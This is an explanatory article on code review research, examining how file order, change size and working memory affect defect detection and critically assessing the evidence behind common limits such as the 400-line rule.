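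The code review experiment allows a rough check for the same behavior. Sixty participants found the defect in the first file, and 26 of them (43 percent) also found the one in the last. Of the 46 who missed it, 16 (35 percent) found the one in the last. If finding a defect led people to stop looking, the first group should have done worse, but they did slightly better. Fregnan and colleagues also tested for a link between finding the two defects and found none. These results aren't conclusive, because careful reviewers are more likely to find both defects, which could hide a tendency to stop after the first.

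Working memory is harder to assess. Adamo and colleagues describe experiments in which people found more second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen after they had found it. One interpretation is that a found target occupies memory while it stays in view. If so, participants who had found the first defect should have done worse at the end of the list, and the counts above don't show this. The code in the earlier files could still have filled reviewers' memory, whether or not they found anything in it. But the first and last files were unconnected, so reviewers could safely forget the first before they reached the last. People can also replace what is in working memory, so it isn't obvious that it runs down during a review. Fregnan and colleagues didn't measure participants' working memory, so their study can't show whether a late position had a larger effect on people with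 less of it.

The remaining explanations are fading attention and stopping early for some other reason, such as boredom or lack of time. Average screen time can't distinguish between them, since it would fall whether everyone read the last file a little faster or a few people hardly opened it. The experiment also had no defects in the second, third or fourth file, so it can't show whether reviewers do worse with each file, as they should if attention fades steadily. Perhaps only the first file has an advantage, because reviewers are fresh when they read it or return to it later. In that case, they would be no more likely to find a defect in the second file than in the fifth.

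An experimenter could seed a defect in every file and give half the participants a break before the last file. One developer in the survey by Rahman and colleagues wrote, "By the time I reach the bottom, I'm tired". A break should help that developer but would not help a reviewer who has another meeting in five minutes.

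## How attention thins as changes grow

A reviewer could read the library's three files in a few minutes, but many changes are far longer. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues used project histories to ask whether each file gets less attention in a larger change, and whether more bugs then get past reviewers.

The researchers collected merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects, 133 of them from the Apache Software Foundation. Only 43 percent of the pull requests had a reviewer. The researchers kept the reviewed ones that changed more than one file, which left 330,343. About 30 percent of these touched ten files or more.

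### Comments per file

Like Fregnan and colleagues, the researchers fitted a hurdle model, but with only two factors: the number of files in the change and whether the file needed a bug fix soon afterwards. Each additional file in a change lowers a given file's odds of getting a comment by about 8.7 percent.

These reductions multiply. If a file has a 20 percent chance of getting a comment, its odds are 0.25. Adding ten files to the change would multiply those odds by 0.913¹⁰, or about 0.40, which lowers them to 0.10, a chance of about 9 percent. Files that do get comments also get 1.7 percent fewer for each additional file.

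If the 20 percent applies to a change of five files, one file gets comments on average. The same calculation gives 1.4 files for a change of fifteen and about one for a change of twenty-five. Reviewers would then be commenting on roughly the same number of files regardless of the size of the change.

This could be because reviewers have a fixed amount of attention, but it could also be because large changes contain about as much difficult code as small ones, plus many trivial edits. If the library's developer renamed the fee calculator, forty other files might each need one new line. A reviewer could read every one of them carefully and have nothing to say, so comments per file would fall sharply even though the reviewer was just as careful.

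The model can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't adjust for the number of lines changed in each file or for the type of file. The Shape of Code's analysis of earlier data estimated that test files get half as many comments as other files, so a change that grows mainly by adding tests would have fewer comments per file anyway. The model also leaves out position and project. Larger changes have more files late in the list, so some of the dilution may be due to the position effect. Projects that often merge large changes may also be ones where people comment little on any change.

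Bouraffa and colleagues report a similar decline. In their data, reviewers commented on every file in two-file changes and on a smaller share as the number of files rose. Part of this decline is probably due to their focus on the order of comments, which exists only when at least two files have comments. A two-file change meets that condition only if both files have comments, while a ten-file change needs comments on only a fifth of its files.

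Reviewers also narrow their reading on purpose. *Code Review Comprehension* (Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers who handled complex changes by reducing the scope of the review or dividing the code into chunks, instead of reading straight through. They are as likely to miss bugs in the files they leave out as if their attention had run out, but a break wouldn't help, and a colleague would have to read those files.

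### How a file gets its label

A comment doesn't show that anyone caught a defect, so Rahman and colleagues also looked at what happened to each file later. For every file, they listed in order the pull requests that had changed it. If the next pull request contained a bug-fixing commit (a saved set of edits) that changed the file, they labeled the file in the earlier pull request as having a latent bug, a defect that had escaped review. They counted a commit as bug-fixing if its message contained "bug", "fix", "fixup", "error", "crash" or "fail".

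Two experienced developers checked 384 commits and agreed with the keyword method in 97 and 99 percent of cases, so it seems to identify fixes well. It is much harder to tell whether a fix repaired something that the previous reviewer should have caught.

Suppose the next change to the library's notice file adjusts the font, and the one after that is called "Fix currency in notice". The procedure would attribute the latent bug to the font change, whose reviewer had no reason to check the dollar signs, and would label the notice file clean in the change that introduced the error. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a fix may concern an older defect, and they treat the label as a proxy.

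The labels also cover only files that someone changed again. There were 756,814 of these file instances, each being one file in one pull request, and 57 percent of them got the label, meaning that the next change was a fix. Judging by the number of pull requests in each size group, the pull requests must have contained at least 1.7 million file instances, so more than half had no next change to examine. The 57 percent therefore doesn't mean that reviewers missed bugs in most files, since the labeled instances make up at most 26 percent of the total.

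A file that developers edit every week can enter the data about fifty times in a year, and a stable one perhaps once, so the results mostly describe files that change often. Rahman and colleagues note that files early in the alphabet may more often be shared core code, which changes a lot and tends to have more defects, but they didn't control for this.

### Latent bugs by position and size

The share of files labeled as having a latent bug rises from 56.7 percent at position 1 to 61.5 percent at position 30. The average position was 8.95 for labeled files and 8.58 for clean ones. In standard deviations, this difference (Cohen's d) is 0.044, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. A randomly chosen labeled file would have a later position than a randomly chosen clean one about 51 times in 100. The difference is statistically significant only because the sample is large.

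Rahman and colleagues argue that a small effect can matter when it recurs across thousands of reviews. That's fair if a file's position causes the effect, but it may not. Only changes with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so comparing first files with thirtieth files also compares all changes with only the largest. In changes of more than twenty files, the overall rate was above 59 percent, so size alone might account for about half of the rise. One result counts against this explanation: the association was somewhat stronger, though still weak, when the researchers grouped files by relative position (Cramér's V was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1).

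A label this noisy would also hide much of a true effect. The result is too weak to add much support to the experimental finding that moving a defect to the last file lowered detection by 25 percentage points, but it doesn't contradict that finding.

The rate also varied with the size of the change. It was above 60 percent in changes with two or three files, 35.1 percent in changes with ten, and above 59 percent in the largest. Rahman and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overload them. They warn teams not to aim for ten files.

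More ordinary explanations are possible. Many changes of two or three files are themselves bug fixes, and code that has just needed one repair often needs another. The 25-point dip is too steep for a trade-off between context and load, which should produce a gentle curve. It could come from a few busy projects that routinely edited the same ten files, for instance to raise a version number. Until someone explains the dip, it's a poor basis for advice about the size of changes.

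The study also reports that the odds of a comment were 17 percent higher for files that later got the latent-bug label, which it calls an "attention-effectiveness gap". The researchers infer that visible review activity doesn't reliably prevent defects. But reviewers tend to comment on code that looks risky, and nobody knows how many bugs those files would have had without the comments. A comment can even cause the label, because if a reviewer lets the author address it in a follow-up change, the message on that change may well contain the word "fix".

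### The source of the 400-line limit

Teams that want to keep changes small usually count lines rather than files, and they typically limit each review to 200 to 400 lines. Atlassian's *code review best practices* gives this figure and credits a study by Cisco, but SmartBear published the study. SmartBear sells Code Collaborator, the tool the Cisco team used for its reviews.

According to SmartBear's own summary, *largest case study code reviews ever* on CM Crossroads, the study covered 50 developers, 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code over the ten months ending in May 2006. That is an average of 1,280 lines per review, three times the limit drawn from the study, though a few enormous reviews may have raised the average.

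The study measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines. SmartBear treats this as a measure of effectiveness, but nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't show what share of them reviewers found. The Cisco data therefore can't support the claim on SmartBear's current page, *Best Practices for Code Review*, that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes will find 70 to 90 percent of defects.

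Mike Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (2009), a blog post about SmartBear's chapter on the study, describes how the defects were counted. The tool's defect records were unreliable, so SmartBear read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted defects from those. A defect was any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review. Reviewers found none in 61 percent of the 300, so every defect in the analysis came from about 117 reviews. The average defect density was 32.

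In reviews of fewer than 200 lines, density was often several times the average. Chance alone can produce that pattern in small reviews. If reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines whatever the size of the review, nearly three-quarters of ten-line reviews would find nothing, but any that found a single defect would have a density of 100. Thousand-line reviews would all be fairly close to 32. The highest points on a chart would belong to the smallest reviews, even though reviewers were equally thorough at every size.

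SmartBear also advertises that defect density is "almost zero after 400" lines, and such a steep fall in the average would need another explanation. Reviewers may have been overwhelmed, or the large reviews may have contained fewer defects per line, for example because they included copied or generated code. The study had no control group or random assignment of review sizes, so it can't show which explanation is right.

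The chapter's other results make the size effect more doubtful. According to Conley, the number of lines reviewers covered per hour had no clear relation to the size of the review, and they found about the same number of defects per hour at every size. Density is the second rate divided by the first, so if neither depended on size, density shouldn't have depended on it much either. At least one of the three findings must be weaker than it sounds.

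The limit also depends on which lines are counted. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's in an interview that for code review it was important to include all lines in a file, even comments and blank space. A team that counts only the added and deleted lines in a diff may therefore be applying the limit to a different quantity.

Later retellings have made the rule firmer. Atlassian adds that reviewers find most defects in the first 200 lines, but the study compared small reviews with large ones and didn't track where in a review the defects turned up. *Modern Code Review*, an online course text, teaches a "400-Line Rule" as one of several rigid limits on human comprehension. It cites a 2025 study by Mariotto and colleagues, which it says found that 66 to 75 percent of all detected defects came from pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. If developers submitted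 most of their code in changes of that size, that share would be high however well reviewers did on them.

### Newer evidence on size

Other research does suggest that reviewers do better on smaller changes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites dos Santos and Nunes (2017), who found that larger patches did worse on every outcome they used as a sign of effective review. It also cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues (2019) in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. Neither finding establishes a size threshold. The same paper quotes Google's rough guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large.

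Most changes written by people are well below any of these limits. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) cites a 2014 study in which the median pull request changed 20 lines, and *Modern Code Review* gives a median of 24 at Google. The limits matter more in practice where coding agents make changes longer. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a practitioner's post that relies on the Cisco figures, reports that the median change grew from 66 lines to 210.

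Small changes may not save time. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that they weren't accepted or merged any sooner than larger ones. It also points out that the widely quoted link between shorter pull requests and faster reviews is based on the time until a pull request closed, which includes any time spent waiting.

Line count is a crude measure of difficulty. In 2013, a developer on the mailing list of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, objected to the Cisco limit, arguing that a huge patch that renames something can be safer than a baffling one-line bug fix. He preferred a rule of one logical change per commit.

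A line count also leaves out the existing code that a reviewer must know. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests and found that 6.5 percent named something in the program outside the change, which is probably an undercount. The odds of such a comment were 35 percent higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, and the pattern was similar for human-written pull requests. The same twenty-line edit may therefore take more knowledge to review in a large program than in a small one.

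## Working memory and defects spread over several places

Two changes of the same length can also differ in how far apart their related lines are. Suppose the library discovers the hundred-dollar notices, and a developer stops them by making the calculator return dollars instead of cents. The same change also stops people without an account from borrowing:

```
src/main/FeeCalculator.java
-   int fee(int daysLate) {
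+   double fee(int daysLate) {
        if (daysLate <= 3) return 0;
-       return daysLate * 20;
+       return daysLate * 0.20;
    }

src/main/LoanDesk.java
    boolean mayBorrow(Borrower b) {
-       return calculator.fee(b.daysLate) < 1000;
+       return b.hasAccount() && calculator.fee(b.daysLate) < 1000;
    }
```

The library refuses loans to anyone who owes $10 or more, so the loan desk's rule sets the limit at 1000, in cents. Now that the calculator returns dollars, that limit is $1,000. A borrower would have to be 5,000 days late, almost fourteen years, before the desk refused a loan. The code still compiles because Java allows a decimal number to be compared with a whole one.

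Neither file looks wrong on its own. To see the defect, a reviewer has to keep in mind that the calculator now returns dollars, that the loan desk uses the result, and that 1000 is a number of cents. The line in the loan desk shows only that it uses the calculator, so the reviewer has to remember the new unit from the calculator's file and work out the old one from the ten-dollar rule, which is in neither file. If the developer hadn't also edited the loan desk, the diff wouldn't have shown that file.

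### Dunsmore's inspection experiments

Researchers first described this problem in studies of how programmers understand code they have to maintain. Soloway and colleagues argued that code is hard to understand when the parts that serve one purpose are in separate places, because readers see one part at a time and guess the rest. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) applied the idea to finding defects in object-oriented programs, which group data and the methods that use it into classes. These methods are often short and rely on methods in other classes, so a reader may have to follow a chain of calls to learn what one line does.

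Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), describes the experiment in detail. Forty-one third-year computer science students at the University of Strathclyde spent up to two hours inspecting about 200 lines of Java on paper. They had already written their own versions of the program, a library system, and the new code let borrowers reserve videos. The students worked in two groups, and each group's code contained ten defects, most of them different from the other group's.

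On average, students found between six and seven of the ten. Nine of the twenty defects required information from outside the 200 lines. Based on Dunsmore's figures for each defect, an average of 51 percent of students found each of these nine, compared with 76 percent for the others. One of the nine, which half the group found, was in a method that deletes reservations once their date has passed. The method compared today's date with the reservation itself instead of the reservation's date, and Java allowed this because the comparison accepts any kind of object. To understand the mistake fully, a student had to know something about four other classes, three of them from Java's own library.

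The gap between the averages is less reliable than it looks. Both groups included the same defect, a loop that deletes items from the list it is stepping through, and nobody found it. Without that defect, the averages are 65 and 76 percent. Dunsmore also noticed the pattern by searching the defects' characteristics after seeing the results, so the same experiment couldn't test it. Two other defects involved several classes but nothing outside the 200 lines, and almost 90 percent of students found them. Perhaps the students had trouble mainly when they had to look beyond the pages in front of them.

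Dunsmore also surveyed 13 software professionals, and 12 said the defects that gave them the most trouble involved information spread over several classes. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the result suggests the problem isn't confined to students.

Two further experiments deliberately included delocalized defects. They mainly compared reading techniques, but they also show how hard the defects were to find. In one, 53 students inspected additions to a hotel booking system. When they read without a special technique, no one found three of the defects, all of them delocalized. Most of the other delocalized defects were each found by fewer than 40 percent of students. That rate isn't especially low, though, because students found only 26 to 30 percent of all the defects.

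One delocalized defect in the hotel system, a mistake about units much like the library's, was easy to find. The code called a method that counts whole days instead of one that counts half-days, and 79 percent of students noticed. Dunsmore suggests that the specification may have revealed the defect, or that students saw that nothing used the half-day method.

The last experiment had 69 students, 14 defects and three reading techniques. Averaged over the techniques, 43 percent of students found a given delocalized defect and 50 percent found a given local one. With each technique, at least 78 percent of students found one particular delocalized defect, but nobody found another. Delocalized defects seem harder to find on average, but knowing only that a defect is delocalized is a poor guide to how hard it will be to find. A defect spread over two distant places may still leave an obvious clue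 in one of them.

Reviewers can't practically follow every connection. Dunsmore estimates that a 200-line inspection could easily grow tenfold if the reader traced everything the code depends on. Cooper (2010), in another thesis on delocalization, points out that nobody knows how far an inspector should pursue one concern before the risk of neglecting others outweighs the benefit.

### A test of memory capacity

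Dunsmore didn't measure the students' memory, so these experiments can't show whether limited working memory caused them to miss defects. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, looked for a connection between working memory capacity and review performance. They built a web page that resembled an ordinary review tool and recruited developers online and at one company. Of the 92 people who submitted at least the first review, 50 finished all three, including 46 professionals.

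Each participant reviewed a small change and then two larger ones, all from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. The researchers had seeded most of the defects, but a few were already in the original code. Participants could see only the changed methods, but they needed no other code to notice the defects, so in this respect the task was easier than Dunsmore's.

Two of the researchers independently judged whether a reviewer would probably have to combine different parts of the code to find each defect, then compared their answers. They classed six of the 22 defects as delocalized. One was in the small change, which lets users rearrange the columns of a table. A method in one file takes a column's old position followed by its new one, but a call in another file passes them in reverse. The same change had two local defects, wrong limits in a pair of checks, which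 a reviewer could spot by reading a single method.

After the reviews, 45 participants took an optional test of working memory capacity. The test alternated letters with simple arithmetic problems. After three to seven letters, participants had to recall the letters in order. The arithmetic makes it hard to keep repeating the letters, so the test measures how much a person can remember while working on something else. Each correct letter earned a point, up to 50. At least half the participants scored 45 or more, which left little room to distinguish good memories from excellent ones.

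### Capacity and delocalized defects

Baum and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to relate working memory to the number of defects found. The correlation is the share of all pairs of participants in which the one with the higher memory score also found more defects, minus the share in which that participant found fewer, with an adjustment for ties.

| Defects | Correlation with memory score |
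|---|---|
| Delocalized | 0.24 |
| Other | −0.01 |
| All | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that, ignoring ties, the person with the better memory score found more delocalized defects in 62 percent of pairs. Baum and colleagues call the association "moderate" in their abstract and "rather small" in their results.

The association is also uncertain. The p-value was 0.019, below the threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had to meet because they ran two tests. However, they tested only for a positive association, which is reasonable when theory predicts the direction. A test for an association in either direction would have given about 0.037 and missed the threshold. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from just above zero to 0.47. With 45 participants, the study also can't rule out a weak association for the other defects, perhaps as high as 0.2.

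Working memory was one of several factors that mattered, and not the most important. In a regression model, scoring ten points higher on the memory test was associated with finding 0.87 more of the six delocalized defects, and forty extra minutes of reviewing with about the same increase. People who reviewed code more often also found more, as did those who took part in a quiet room at the company instead of online. For all defects together, review time was the only factor strong enough to be included in the model.

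Baum and colleagues suggest, based on a plot of the results, that a high memory score is necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects. Few participants had low scores, so the evidence that a high score is necessary is weak.

### The small change and the large ones

Participants found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent of those in the larger ones. They also worked more efficiently on the small change, finding 15.7 defects per hour compared with 9.5. The averages that Baum and colleagues report also allow a separate calculation for delocalized defects:

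| Change | Lines shown | Delocalized defects found | Other defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 76% (1 defect) | 50% (2 defects) |
| Large change A | 490 | 35% (2 defects) | 35% (7 defects) |
| Large change B | 233 | 21% (3 defects) | 41% (7 defects) |

In the small change, the delocalized defect was easier to find than the local ones. This fits the idea that reviewers can combine separate pieces of code well enough when there isn't much else to read. But each change had its own defects, and those in the small change may just have been easier.

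The researchers reduced this problem by comparing defects of one kind. The small change and change A both contained calls that supplied values in the wrong order, and change A had two of these calls. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76 percent) found the swapped values. In change A, between 32 and 40 percent found them, depending on the call and on whether participants reviewed that change second or third. The differences from the small change were large and statistically significant for both calls in both review positions.

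Fatigue probably didn't contribute much, even though everyone reviewed the small change first. Participants who saw change A last found its swapped values about as often as those who saw it earlier.

It's less clear that the larger changes overloaded anyone's memory. If they had, they should have affected people with low memory scores most, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. Participants may instead have read the larger changes less carefully. Dividing the average review time by the number of lines shown gives about 16 seconds per line for the small change, 7 for change B and 3 for change A. Participants may have spent some of the extra time on the small change getting used to the page and the unfamiliar program, but that probably doesn't explain the whole fivefold difference.

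Distance is another possible cause. In the small change, the method and the faulty call were next to each other, so a reviewer could compare them almost at a glance. Related code is rarely far apart in a short change. The experiment supports the advice to keep changes small, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having less to read and how much from having related lines close together.

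### The order of the parts

Baum and colleagues also varied the order of the parts within the larger changes. Their theory of good reading orders predicts that reviewers will work at least as efficiently, and sometimes more so, when related parts are close together. Each participant saw one of the large changes in an order that was better by this theory and the other in a worse one.

The median participant found 10.1 defects per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one. The averages were closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.26). The most encouraging comparison, in which both orders kept the parts of each file together, had medians of 8.7 and 5.5, but it included only 18 participants and wasn't significant either (p = 0.11). When the orders could mix parts of different files, the median was higher with the better order, but the average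 was higher with the worse one.

These results neither confirm the theory nor count much against it. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they had 50, divided into three groups. Another 37 people gave up during the larger reviews. Baum and colleagues point out that 23 of them (62 percent) were looking at one of the worst orders when they quit, but that is about what chance would produce. Nearly two-thirds of the large reviews used a bad order, because one of the three groups compared two bad orders with each other.

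Twenty-six participants thought the change shown in the worse order was more complicated, 13 thought the opposite and 11 saw no difference. One described the worse order as "pure code chaos". But participants were almost evenly divided on which change they had understood better, so a confusing order may annoy reviewers more than it stops them from understanding the code.

### Why capacity isn't the same as relief

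The correlation between working memory capacity and the number of delocalized defects people find doesn't establish that reducing the load on memory with a tool would help people with less capacity find more. Researchers can't randomly assign memory capacity, so people with high scores may differ in other ways, such as reasoning better in general or having more patience for a tiring test.

Differences in patience or effort can't easily explain the whole result, because patience and effort should have helped people find local defects too. Better reasoning is harder to rule out, since it might matter only for defects that take several steps to work out. There were also only six delocalized defects, and three of them were swapped values, so the correlation may partly reflect how people deal with that one mistake.

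Even if a better memory causes people to find more defects, reducing the load on memory might not. In the library's change, a tool could display the fee calculator beside the loan desk. This would help a reviewer who had read that the fee was now in dollars and then forgotten, but it would do little for someone who never wondered what the 1000 stood for.

Reviewers with good working memory may also do better partly because they have learned more about programming over the years. Baum and colleagues cite Bergersen and Gustafsson (2011), who found that working memory affects programming performance through programming knowledge. If the same is true of review, a tool can't make up for that difference in knowledge during one review. In this experiment, though, years of Java experience barely correlated with finding delocalized defects (0.07), which gives that explanation little support.

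A direct test would change the load on memory rather than rely on differences between reviewers. The comparison of orders was an attempt at this. Among the 11 participants with lower memory scores who saw the orders that kept files together, the median was 10.1 defects per hour with the better order and 5.3 with the worse one. We would expect this pattern if a good order relieves memory, but 11 people are far too few to establish it. In a clearer test, half the reviewers might see each changed method beside the calls to it, while the other half see the usual list. If the new layout works by relieving memory, it should help most with delocalized defects and among people with low memory scores.

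Later research hasn't settled the question. *Code Review Comprehension* is based on observing ten experienced reviewers during 25 of their own reviews. It starts from the premise that understanding the change is the reviewer's main challenge, but observation can't isolate the part memory plays in that understanding. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman and colleagues still describe the effect of file order on cognitive load as unclear. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites earlier arguments that mixing unrelated edits in one change raises the load on reviewers. Those arguments are a reason to test splitting such changes, but they aren't evidence that splitting works.

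A review aid can also add cognitive load. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, a blog post about an experiment with junior professional developers, reports that guidance didn't always help, because reviewers had to understand the guidance as well as the code. A checklist meant to spare reviewers from remembering what to look for could have the same problem.

Baum and colleagues propose that a team could give changes likely to contain delocalized defects to reviewers with high memory scores. The test takes about ten minutes, but a correlation of 0.24 between memory scores and finding these defects is a weak basis for choosing between two colleagues. Ignoring ties, the one with the lower score would find more of them nearly four times in ten. Working memory is a component of general intelligence, so the scores are sensitive. The researchers made the test optional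 for that reason, and employees might well object to having their reviews assigned by score. Giving the reviewer more time would avoid that objection, and review time was more strongly associated with finding these defects.

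## Other orders for presenting the files

A team could arrange the files in a change to suit whoever reviews it, instead of picking a particular reviewer. The theory of reading orders that did so poorly in the 50-person experiment came from an earlier study, in which Baum and colleagues asked developers how they would arrange a change themselves.

### What developers asked for

The researchers printed each part of a real change on its own sheet of paper, shuffled the sheets, and asked 12 developers to sort them for review while thinking aloud. They then showed each developer a different arrangement and asked why the developer's own was better. They drew up some rules from the answers and checked the rules in a survey of 201 reviewers. The survey described changes abstractly. For example, a "blue" method used data from a "green" one, and a "purple" method had nothing to do with either.

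Of 123 respondents, 102 preferred an order that kept related methods together and 14 preferred one that separated them. Most people disliked an order with even one unrelated part between related ones, and two unrelated parts were no worse.

The second rule is to give information before the reviewer needs it, for instance by showing a method before the code that calls it. In the survey, 111 of 130 respondents put this "bottom-up" order among the best. Many interviewed developers preferred the opposite order, with the caller first, so there may be no order that suits everyone. When the two rules conflict, the theory puts grouping first, as did 76 percent of the respondents who had a preference.

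The other principles are to treat closely related parts as one block when arranging the rest, to show related parts on screen together if possible, and to use an order the reviewer can understand. Baum lists the principles on a web page called *BBS Ordering Principles* and thinks they probably apply to many things besides code.

All of this evidence concerns what developers believe helps them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this and call for direct tests. They also cite a study by McNamara and colleagues in which knowledgeable readers learned more from a less coherent text, presumably because they had to think harder. An order that makes a change very easy to follow might likewise make a reviewer passive.

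### From the principles to a list

The researchers treat a change as a network of parts linked by relations such as "calls", so that a program can compare two orders. A group is one part plus every part linked to it in the same way, such as a method and all its callers. An order keeps a group together if nothing else comes between its members. One order is better than another if it keeps together every group that the other does and at least one more. If both keep the same groups together, the better one follows the preferred direction in every group where the other does and in at least one more.

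Suppose the library halves late fees for children, and the change has five files:

- `YouthRule` is new and decides who counts as a child.
- `CardPrinter` calls it to print "Junior" on a library card.
- `FeeCalculator` calls it to decide whether to halve the fee.
- `LoanDesk` calls the fee calculator before lending a book.
- `NoticeMailer` calls the fee calculator to write a notice.

The files form two groups. One contains the youth rule and the two files that call it, the card printer and the fee calculator. The other contains the fee calculator and its own callers, the loan desk and the notice mailer. The fee calculator belongs to both groups, so it has to go in the middle, with the rest of one group on each side. Bottom-up order then puts the youth rule first and the fee calculator before its callers.

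| Position | Alphabetical | By the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CardPrinter` | `YouthRule` |
| 2 | `FeeCalculator` | `CardPrinter` |
| 3 | `LoanDesk` | `FeeCalculator` |
| 4 | `NoticeMailer` | `LoanDesk` |
| 5 | `YouthRule` | `NoticeMailer` |

The alphabetical list keeps the second group together but splits the first, so a reviewer reads two files that depend on the youth rule before learning who counts as a child. The theory's list keeps both groups together, so it is better. The full definition also treats each intact group as a single block and repeats the comparison, which gives the same result here. A reviewer who prefers to start with the callers could read the theory's list from bottom to top.

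If the developer had called the new file `AgeRule`, alphabetical order would have matched the theory's order exactly. Whether alphabetical order helps the reviewer depends on the file names, which nobody chose for that purpose.

The theory doesn't always give a single best order. By its criteria, the list above is no better than the same list with the last two files swapped. If the loan desk also called the card printer to replace lost cards, no list could keep all three groups together, and the theory would leave several lists unranked. It also doesn't account for how important each file is.

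### Where reviewers go on their own

Reviewers can already depart from alphabetical order. Bouraffa and colleagues counted a review as out of order if the reviewer went back up the list at least once to comment on an earlier file, and found that 44.6 percent were. That criterion is easy to meet, and a reviewer who comments on many files has more chances to meet it. The share rose from 35 percent of reviews with comments on two files to 52 percent with three and 60 percent with four.

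If reviewers had commented on each file once, in random order, those shares would have been 50, 83 and 96 percent, so reviewers stayed much closer to the list than they would have by chance. Even among out-of-order reviews with comments on ten files, about half began with the file listed first among the ten. Most of these reviewers seem to have followed the list but departed from it at times.

The researchers checked whether the 10,377 out-of-order reviews followed some other rule. In 20.6 percent, the comments went from the file with the most changed lines to the one with the fewest. In 17.6 percent, they went from the file whose edits most resembled the pull request's title and description to the one whose edits resembled them least. Of the reviews with comments on both test files and other code, 29 percent had the comments on test files first.

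These percentages are weak evidence that reviewers chose files by size or relevance. Most of the matches came from reviews with comments on only a few files, where accidental matches are common. With two files, someone who works up from the bottom of the list will go from largest to smallest about half the time. In longer reviews, where accidental matches are rare, the link with file size and relevance almost disappeared.

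Bouraffa and colleagues also found that reviewers commented on 42.1 percent of the files in out-of-order reviews and 39.0 percent in alphabetical ones. They suggest that tools should encourage reviewers to depart from the default order. But a reviewer who comments on more files is more likely to go back to an earlier one, so thorough reviews would tend to be out of order even if the order had no effect on thoroughness.

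### Largest changes first

Sorting by the number of changed lines is the easiest alternative to build, since the tool already has the numbers. Bagirov and colleagues tried it on the 9,475 past reviews from JetBrains. As in their comparison with a random shuffle, they used a score that is higher when the first file with a comment is nearer the top. The score rose from about 0.54 for alphabetical order to 0.56 for largest first, a statistically significant but tiny increase. The share of files with comments among the top ten did not improve.

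The gain was larger for files in Kotlin, one of the project's two main languages, where the score rose from 0.45 to 0.54. Java files showed no clear difference. The researchers also looked at files that reviewers passed over in the first round and commented on only later, which a better order should help most. The scores for these files were almost the same, 0.36 and 0.37, though only 235 reviews contained such files.

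The researchers rearranged old lists and checked where the comments would have appeared, so nobody reviewed files in the new order. They point out that the reviewers had worked from alphabetical lists, which favors alphabetical order in the comparison. Another bias favors the new order, because a file with 300 changed lines gives a reviewer more to comment on than a file with three, whether or not its defects are worse. In the library's first change, the wrong comparison sign was in a file with one changed line.

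### Likely trouble spots first

A more ambitious tool would predict which files need attention and show those first. Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) tested such an order in *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction and Its Impact in Practice*. They asked 29 experienced developers at a company to review two real five-file changes each, one in alphabetical order and the other starting with the files that had drawn a comment or needed revision in the company's original review. Some participants reviewed only one change, which left 55 reviews.

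| | Trouble spots first (27 reviews) | Alphabetical (28 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the first three files | 63 | 39 |
| Comments on the last two files | 9 | 25 |
| General comments | 5 | 1 |
| All comments | 77 | 65 |
| Comments that hit a known problem | 40 | 27 |

Participants wrote 23 percent more comments per review when the trouble spots came first, and the median review took 11.4 minutes in both orders. This result is encouraging but easy to overinterpret.

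The researchers ordered the files using trouble spots they already knew about, not predictions, to learn whether a perfect predictor would be worth building. Bouraffa and colleagues describe the test as if participants had used the prediction method itself. When Olewicki and colleagues did build a predictor, they checked it only against old reviews. In changes of ten or more files, it put 69 to 78 percent of the trouble spots in the first half of the list, depending on the project, compared with 51 to 68 percent for alphabetical order.

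The differences could also be due to chance. Participants commented on 23 of the 80 trouble spots (29 percent) when those came first and on 18 of 88 (20 percent) when the files were in alphabetical order. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

More importantly, the researchers seeded no defects, so their list of known problems includes only those the original reviewers and authors noticed. If those people had missed a defect in a file that looked unproblematic, the new order would have moved that file towards the end, where participants left 9 comments instead of 25. A predictor trained on past comments could likewise direct reviewers to the places they already tend to check.

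Sorting by risk can also separate files that belong together. In C++, programmers often declare a function in a "header" file and write its code in another. In three of the 27 reviews with trouble spots first, a participant commented that the header was missing, then found it further down and deleted the comment. Baum and colleagues' rule about keeping related parts together would have prevented this.

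### Dependencies and guided tours

When Rahman and colleagues asked developers what order they would like, the most popular answer was to follow the dependencies between files (489 mentions), followed by grouping files by module or purpose (452) and putting critical changes first (405). Only 20 people mentioned the size of the change, which would be the easiest alternative for tools to offer.

Dependency order is close to what the theory recommends, although developers in this survey described it as running from high-level code down to details, the reverse of bottom-up. There is little evidence on whether it helps. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Geffen and Maoz (2016) on the order of methods within a class, in which people tended to understand the code faster when methods that call each other were close together. The result wasn't statistically significant, and the task wasn't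 code review.

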